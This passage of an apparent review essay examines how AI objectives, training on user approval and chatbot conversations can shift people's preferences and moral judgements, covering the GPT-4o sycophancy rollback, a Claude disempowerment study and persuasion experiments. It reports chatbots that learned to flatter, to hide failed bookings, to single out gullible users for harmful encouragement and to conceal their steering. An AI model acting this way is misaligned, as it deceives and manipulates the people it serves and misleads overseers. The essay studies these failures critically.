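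Myopic scoring, which counts only immediate reward, stops the assistant from changing Bob's preferences to earn more reward later. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep him one. Myopic scoring also fails with clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of the user's trust.

The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right preferences, so she still has to solve most of the problem. One candidate, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. But nobody can put a user in that condition and ask her what she wants. The choice can also backfire, as when privileging Derek's ambition makes him a miserable poet.

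ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every θ the user could reach scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among such policies, the assistant picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. This never requires comparing the scores of different selves, and it allows some influence. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the current Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, at least one possible self scores each action below doing nothing, so the assistant must do nothing, which keeps Bob safe but leaves Diana on the couch.

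Several of these objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. A news feed, for instance, has to show its stories in some order. In the clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers have suggested shortening the horizon to prevent influence, and others have suggested lengthening it. Carroll and colleagues show that either change can work or backfire.

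A short horizon helps prevent manipulation in two ways. A system that plans two steps ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes five. And when influencing the user lowers reward at first, a short horizon may not leave enough time to make up the loss, as with Bob at two steps. The paper proves a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no randomness, where a change in the user cannot be reversed. If the long-run average reward after the change is even slightly higher than the best average without it, then for a long enough horizon the real-time objective always favours changing the user.

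A long horizon helps when influencing users increases reward at first but reduces it by more later. A system that optimizes only the next step will always choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make people addicted.

One example in the appendix shows that lengthening the horizon can either create or remove an incentive to influence the user. Without influence, the reward is 1 at every step. With influence, it is −10 at each of the first two steps, 9 at the third, and 1 less at each step after that. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove it.

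It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on expected watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results produces the policy a long-horizon planner would have found, if the system's predictions are accurate enough. Krueger and colleagues had made the related point that a training set-up can accidentally reveal the value of influence to a system that appears to have a short horizon. Real recommenders also filter and reorder their suggestions, and nobody has measured how much this weakens the effect.

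### Whether the designer has only left something out

A sceptic may reply that this is all ordinary misspecification. People have preferences about how their preferences change, and the original Bob presumably objects both to the content and to becoming a conspiracy theorist. If the designers had included that second objection in the objective, the assistant would not have influenced him.

This is partly right. Carroll and colleagues grant that their reward functions cannot directly score a move from one θ to another, and that adding such scores might help to represent personal autonomy. They also prove that a fixed objective can express any rule for scoring whole histories of what happened and how the user changed. They do this by having the state record everything so far and giving the entire reward at the last step. So once designers have decided which changes are acceptable, the mathematics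 allows them to build that decision into an ordinary objective, and if they leave it out, they have misspecified the objective.

The proof doesn't help them settle the question, though, because the changed Bob has preferences about preference change too. Suppose the original Bob can give a negative score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Under the real-time objective with ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy. With a hundred steps, he would have to score it below −8,900. If he did, the changed Bob could raise his own scores to make the change worthwhile again. The two could keep responding to each other this way without end, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting.

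The designers could end the bidding by counting only Bob's original preferences. That seems right for Bob, because the assistant would otherwise be exploiting him. But as a general rule, it would leave Diana on the couch and a Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist still believing in conspiracies. The designers could add exceptions for these cases, but an assistant that helps millions of people with everything from exercise to politics will meet cases they didn't anticipate, so it would need a general account of which changes are acceptable. Users' preferences can't provide that account when the dispute is about which of those preferences to trust.

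The user who scored doing nothing higher both before and after her change is a case of simple design fault. An objective exists that is correct by every preference she might come to have, and the designers failed to choose it. No such objective exists for Bob or Diana. Some objectives may still be better for them than others, since there can be moral reasons to side with one self over another. But finding those reasons is a different job from getting a system to pursue a stated goal, and better techniques for learning what people want won't be enough. The problem remains even though the paper assumes that the designers already know every possible θ and how each one arises.

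### Limits on how a person changes

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to add some of what the DR-MDP leaves out. They take ParetoUD as a warning that caution alone would often lead a system to recommend inaction. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, because people form their preferences by acting, talking and using tools. They conclude that alignment should govern how an assistant influences people over time.

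Their model describes the user in more detail. It divides her preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and keeps her beliefs in a separate variable, so a designer can at least record that Anna has learned a new timetable and kept her values. The model also separates the assistant's actions from the structure of the interaction, which is how the product presents information and frames options. Anna's planner showed every commitment as a block of time. That display is part of the structure, and a product designer could change it without retraining the assistant.

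The assistant then tries to improve an estimate of the user's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns inner coherence. If D(t) measures how far the layers of her preferences disagree at step t, a policy is acceptable only if

Σ γᵗ · D(t) ≤ ε

where γ gives less weight to later conflict and ε is the amount of conflict the designers will tolerate. In the paper's example, a person works longer hours to support a family, and the hours begin to damage the family life they were for. Another limit is reflective endorsement. It caps how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, looking back from the preferences she has at the end.

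The endorsement limit has the same weakness as the final objective. A Bob who has become a happy conspiracy theorist will look back with approval, as Elsa would on her cult. The coherence limit may not catch them either, because a convert whose wants, identity and values all point the same way can have less inner conflict than she had before. Kanwal and Tran also want bounds against manipulation, and in these cases those bounds would have to do nearly all the work. To set them, designers need an account of which influence is manipulative, and they are back with Ammann's problem. (They would also need to pick a value for ε, and it is hard to say what would justify one.)

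### When a faithful assistant holds people back

Lock-in doesn't require an objective that rewards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, simulate 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve the person best in present social conditions, which keep changing. In the simplest version, with one person,

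dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of her with strength α, experience pulls her towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. Because the picture is an average of her past, it is always somewhat out of date. If conditions change at a steady speed v, her values trail behind E by

v · (α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002 per step), a person whom the assistant doesn't influence trails by 0.04. She trails by 0.08 at the default α of 0.1, and by 0.24 when α is 0.5. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's pull on its user and isn't alignment in either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's sense.

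People in the simulation rely on their assistant as long as its picture matches them, even if neither matches the world. Person and assistant can therefore both fall behind changes in the world without the person noticing. After a large, sudden change in conditions, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants. Assistants that updated their picture faster reduced the problem.

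These assistants carry out each request faithfully, according to their best picture of the user, but their influence still causes harm. They are therefore a possible case of harm under a correct objective, although the harm here is that values fail to change. However, the result depends heavily on E. The model assumes that there is a best set of values for the times and that experience draws people towards it. Since an assistant can only pull people back towards their past, these assumptions guarantee that no pull is best. In a society that was becoming crueller, the same delay would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. The simulation describes one way that lock-in could happen but contains no data on whether real assistants cause it.

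### Telling a change from noise

An assistant can't respect a change in someone's preferences unless it can recognise one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady people's moral choices are when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, alcohol use and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 such choices. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them.

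The results come from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They changed their answers least often on the easy pairs, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models' predictions for new cases matched. AI models trained on participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

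Anyone who uses a DR-MDP with real people has to distinguish changes in their preferences from noise in their answers. An assistant that treated every changed answer as a new θ would find normative ambiguity everywhere, while dismissing every change as noise would lock in whatever the user said first. A person who answers the same question differently within one session probably hasn't changed her values, but a drift over two weeks is harder to interpret. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. One who stops counting a patient's drinking against him may have decided on reflection that it shouldn't matter, or she may be tired of weighing eight features at once.

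## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Keswani and colleagues could not always tell a change of mind from noise, and a company that runs a chatbot usually learns far less about any one person than they did. Users occasionally rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If the company trains its chatbot on those ratings, it treats users' momentary approval as a measure of what they want. If the chatbot then changes their values for the worse, the obvious diagnosis is that the company misspecified the objective and needs a better one.

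### How a rating becomes a reward

Companies build chatbots in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people or other models have written. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, one or more reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

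People can't score every answer themselves, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In the standard version, it gives each answer to a prompt x a score r, and training fits the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

This is the Boltzmann model of choice again, with only two options. As with Anna's Sundays, the formula records which option people chose but not why. If raters tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, agreement earns a higher score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can then amplify this habit, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the preference model scores highly. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them.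 To correct this, the paper proposes choosing the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all possible models that are no more sycophantic than the one before RLHF.

A company has reason to train its chatbot on users' ratings, because they are free, whereas it has to pay professional raters, and because satisfied users tend to come back. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why these ratings can be a poor guide to users' interests. People like to hear that they are right, and they rate an answer before its consequences occur. Often they can't see what the chatbot did, for instance whether it really booked the flight. A few may even use their ratings to teach it to misbehave.

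*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes similar faults in clicks from real users. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model that predicted clicks scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the model came to score those highly too. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on the predictions and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

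Better information would fix some of these faults. A user who learns that the chatbot never booked her flight will take back her thumbs-up. But if she enjoys being told she was right in a quarrel, she may keep approving even after she learns that the chatbot flatters everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, after seeing how the new version behaved, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

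The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed.

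A small calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

where r₁ is the primary signal and r₂ the users' clicks. The primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the clicks score the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 1 point. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by half a point, although neither signal has changed. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

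Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version, people seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. The A/B test counted clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. It therefore favoured much the same quality as the new training signal and couldn't reveal that approval was the wrong target.

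Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to invite volunteers to try some models early. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer, but it would not help someone like Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist. Rewarding satisfaction over a longer period can also itself create an influence incentive.

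The update is an easy case for the correct-objective test. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so a model that pursued the goals in it would not have flattered people in this way. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". It is much less clear whether the flattery changed anyone's values, since the update was fully live for only a few days and OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of users.

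### Whether approval is to blame for sycophancy

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that ratings cause most sycophancy. They studied three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and gave each copy three tests. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

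After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the self-image test, for example, SmolLM3's score rose from 41 to 77 per cent during fine-tuning, then fell to 74 per cent after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is probably more to blame than users' preferences.

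Earlier evidence about the first stage conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models straight after pre-training, but that a check on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this. Yang and colleagues also worked with small models, and none of the training recipes they describe included live clicks like those OpenAI added. Their result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's explanation of its own update, but it suggests that a company could stop using clicks and still have a sycophantic chatbot.

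Sycophancy is still a form of misspecification. Developers who fine-tune a model on flattering examples have also given it a training signal that differs from what they intended, and they need to look for the fault in those examples.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested how far training on approval could push a model beyond flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations of one or two exchanges, the simulated users approved or disapproved, and an algorithm made the approved answers more likely in the next round. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

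| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed, which the user couldn't see | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the dangers |
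| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It is implausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version with two kinds of user. Those whose backgrounds implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot approved of harmful encouragement, while the independent-minded users did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adapting to what each group approves of earns the most reward, and companies want much the same skill when they personalise a product.

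The safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of making bookings, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

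When the researchers let one of these models write out its reasoning privately, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. But it adds to the difficulty with Christiano's definition of alignment, because an observer who relied on the model's description of its motives might have concluded that it was trying to help.

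The experiment supports only part of the claim that a faulty objective changes people's values. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than the existing term "feedback tampering", because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting effect on the person, such as a change in preferences or values. Their chatbots mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users had from the beginning. The study included no real users, but the researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority who reward harmful answers would be enough to produce the behaviour. They also got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, though all of these are now well behind current models.

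Those gullible users had recognisable backgrounds. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot can't tell who wants flattery. They trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying from zero to half the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are to blame. Forum readers had blamed the writer in half of them.

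Two measures from signal-detection theory separate a model that has lost its judgement from one that has become lenient. Let H be the share of blameless writers whom the model tells they are not in the wrong, and F the share of blameworthy writers whom it tells the same. The function z converts each share into a distance on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups and c how reluctant it is to clear anyone. Before training, the model cleared about 61 per cent of blameless writers and 34 per cent of blameworthy ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. On the trend across the runs, making half the training users validation seekers lowered c by 0.46 and left d′ slightly higher. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it cleared more people in both groups. The share of blameworthy writers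 it cleared rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 points of validation seekers in training.

Asking for honesty made little difference. The rise was 11 points for blameworthy writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 for those who made no request. The model therefore flattered people who wanted candour, because other users liked flattery. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the results were instead much like those of Williams and colleagues. The model cleared validation seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were to blame, and was stricter with others than before.

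These users were simulated too, and most of the results come from one small model. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models were more likely than their original versions to clear writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty, although other differences between the models could explain this.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

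In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the study used data that outsiders don't have.

They define values much as we do here. In their account, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her values, or her actions less in line with them. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The chatbot could lead her to believe the forest is scrubland. It could press her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the forest. Or she could ask it to write her public comment, and send it even though it doesn't express her view.

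A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make such harm more likely. For value judgements, the main sign is that the user hands moral questions over to the chatbot. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, gives these approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
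|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across her life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates can still involve many people. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076 per cent rate of severe potential for reality distortion would mean about 76,000 conversations a day. The figure for value judgements would be about 48,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, and was below 1 per cent in software development.

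A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The rates are best read as orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating them as precise.

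In the more serious cases of value judgement distortion, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and sometimes told users to end a relationship. Users usually accepted this without argument.

The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action on a false belief. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent relatives or romantic interests messages written by Claude and then said things like "it wasn't me". The study found no such cases for value judgements in the main sample. Sharma and colleagues caution that the method could detect harm only if it showed in the same conversation, and that people can lose sight of their values without noticing.

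Even a confirmed case would not necessarily be a change in values. The definition compares a person's judgements with the values she holds, so it works only if those values don't change. Suppose Anna asks Claude whether she visits her mother too often, accepts its verdict, and a year later sincerely believes she owes her mother very little. That belief is a distorted judgement by her old values but an authentic one by her new values. The study's framework doesn't specify which values to use, and a single conversation would not show that they had changed.

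### A rise without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

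Personal topics became more common during the year, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The people who rate conversations may have changed too. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall. The study can't separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

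### What users approve of and what a preference model rewards

Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. A company that trained directly on these ratings would risk encouraging the behaviour. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

When there were signs of actual harm, approval depended on the kind of harm. It fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or made judgements untrue to them. (The main sample had no cases of such judgements, but the rated conversations evidently included some.) Approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

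Anthropic trains on more than raw clicks, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. As N grows, the kept answer more clearly reflects what the preference model rewards.

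Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model picks one of N sampled answers. A model that always avoided disempowering answers would pick one only if all N were disempowering, which has probability 0.5ᴺ, or less than one in four billion for 32 answers. An indifferent model would pick a disempowering answer half the time, whatever the value of N. Anthropic's preference model behaved more like the indifferent one, and selecting answers by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

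This result counts against a simple version of the approval explanation, because the preference model's scores did not match the apparent preferences of the users who clicked. But it shows that asking for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not protect people's independence of judgement. The prompts were artificial, and another Claude model graded whether answers were disempowering. Its grades were inconsistent, and it sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice because the first added a phrase like "but you know best".

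### What a better signal would leave behind

A better training signal could prevent many of these harms, but the improvement needed depends on the harm. Some people send a message that Claude wrote and later regret it, so a company could train on ratings collected a week afterwards. Delayed ratings would not help with users who have adopted a delusion, since they remain grateful. For those cases, the company could have someone check Claude's claims and reward accuracy. Value judgements are harder to deal with, because a user who has adopted the chatbot's standards may feel no regret, and there may be no factual mistake to find.

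*Position* (2026) calls for chatbots designed around users' well-being and argues that short-term approval conflicts with people's long-term interests. It describes relatives who read a user's conversations and found that the user had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for an increasingly detached view of reality. A training signal based on well-being might penalise such conversations, but its designers would need to decide what counts as well-being, including for people who disagree about it.

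Some users also want to leave decisions to someone else. Anthropic observes that people in these conversations are mostly not passive victims of manipulation, since they ask Claude what to do and Claude tells them. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

Suppose Ruth is tired of quarrelling with her sister and asks her AI assistant to decide who is right whenever they disagree. It doesn't flatter her, and it sides with her sister about half the time. She checks a few of its verdicts and thinks they are fair. After a year, she rarely asks herself what is fair before she asks the assistant. This change doesn't depend on training the assistant on thumbs-up ratings, and it would probably still happen if the assistant were rewarded for honesty or for users' satisfaction over many years.

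Whether Ruth has been harmed is open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not a problem in itself, and patients routinely defer to doctors. They also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering her even if it is meant to help. Someone who takes moral guidance from a religious authority could reasonably reject that view. If the intended objective is to do what Ruth wishes, her assistant has met it, and any harm has occurred under a correct objective. If the developers intended the assistant to protect her independence, it has failed, but correcting it would mean refusing something she knowingly asked for.

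Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models to reward empowerment. Their own grader shows one way this could go wrong, since a chatbot might learn to give the same verdicts and add that the user knows best. They also suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users, as people do in close relationships. A check-in might reveal that Ruth had never meant the arrangement to go so far. If she said she was happy with it, her answer would be harder to interpret, because the assistant would have made most of her judgments for the past year.

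## Two experiments on whether talking to a chatbot changes values

Ruth may say that she is happy to let her assistant settle her quarrels, but nobody recorded how she judged fairness before she started using it. The study of Claude's transcripts also lacked this kind of baseline. In an experiment, researchers can measure people's values or judgments before and after they talk to a chatbot, and use a control group to estimate what would have happened anyway. Two experiments from 2026 used this design. Researchers told the chatbot to change people's moral judgments in one experiment and not to steer people at all in the other.

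### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the same act again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

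For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The persuading chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's model Doubao, argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It brought up points such as the person's motives and the pressure he was under to lower a rating, and harm he could have foreseen or alternatives he had neglected to raise one.

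The table gives the average immorality ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chat on an unrelated topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 people who returned had given at least one rating above 5. In this larger group, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. These raw ratings are a better guide than the paper's effect sizes, some of which are inconsistent. For example, the largest effect at follow-up is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results.

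The chatbot had only a modest overall effect on participants' views on punishment straight after the chat, and no detectable overall effect two weeks later. At follow-up, however, participants did want more punishment for the acts the chatbot had told them to judge more strictly. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect on punishment was limited because the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality.

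Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the steering, but the evidence is indirect. A person can notice that a chatbot keeps finding excuses for the manager and still enjoy talking to it, and the researchers did not ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

### Ratings that would have moved anyway

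The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is a problem because extreme ratings tend to move there anyway. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as their mood or a detail they noticed. When a rating is unusually high, chance has probably pushed it up, so the next one will probably be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, warned that researchers can mistake it for social influence in studies where people rate the same things twice.

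Suppose everyone's settled view of every act is 5, but each time they rate an act they are equally likely to say 3 or 7. They talk to a chatbot that has no effect, then rate the acts again. The acts first rated 3 now average 5, because half of them get a 3 and half a 7. The same is true of the acts first rated 7. Under the rule in this experiment, the chatbot would seem to have raised the low ratings and lowered the high ones by two points each. A control group that mixes low and high ratings would average 5 both times, because the rises and falls cancel out.

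The steady 5.4 in the control condition is therefore not reassuring by itself. In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither set changed significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings that the chatbot targeted did. This supports an immediate effect, although for leniency the difference between the conditions was only just significant (p = 0.045).

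The results after two weeks are less clear. Control ratings that began above 5 had fallen, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, and those that began below 5 had risen somewhat. A likely reason these changes didn't appear sooner is that people can remember and repeat a rating they gave five minutes earlier, but not one they gave two weeks earlier.

Teng and colleagues argue that the persuasion lasted because the ratings it had lowered held steady between the second and third measurements, while the high control ratings fell. But to know whether an effect lasted, we need to compare the total change from before the chat to two weeks after it with the same change in the matching controls, which the paper doesn't report. If high ratings fall by half a point in two weeks without any persuasion, then a fall of half a point after persuasion doesn't show a lasting effect. Regression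 to the mean would have to be very strong to explain the rise of about one and a half points in the low ratings, though that figure comes from only 26 people.

Some real influence may well remain. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) added a control group to a well-known conformity experiment and found that regression had distorted the results, but that people still conformed.

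Another weakness of the control condition is that nobody in it discussed the moral scenarios. Thinking for five minutes about why the manager promoted his relative might soften a harsh judgment even if the chatbot was neutral.

### Choosing the direction at random

Researchers can avoid the problem of regression by randomly assigning which way the chatbot argues. Lyu, Kim and colleagues did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), using two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their randomly assigned chatbot, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

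In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would lead to the better outcome, so rules and consequences favor different choices. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both favor rejecting the act. Someone who rejects the harm in nearly all of the second ten but accepts it in many of the first is paying attention to consequences, while someone who rejects it in all twenty is following a rule. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two sets to calculate a separate score for each inclination.

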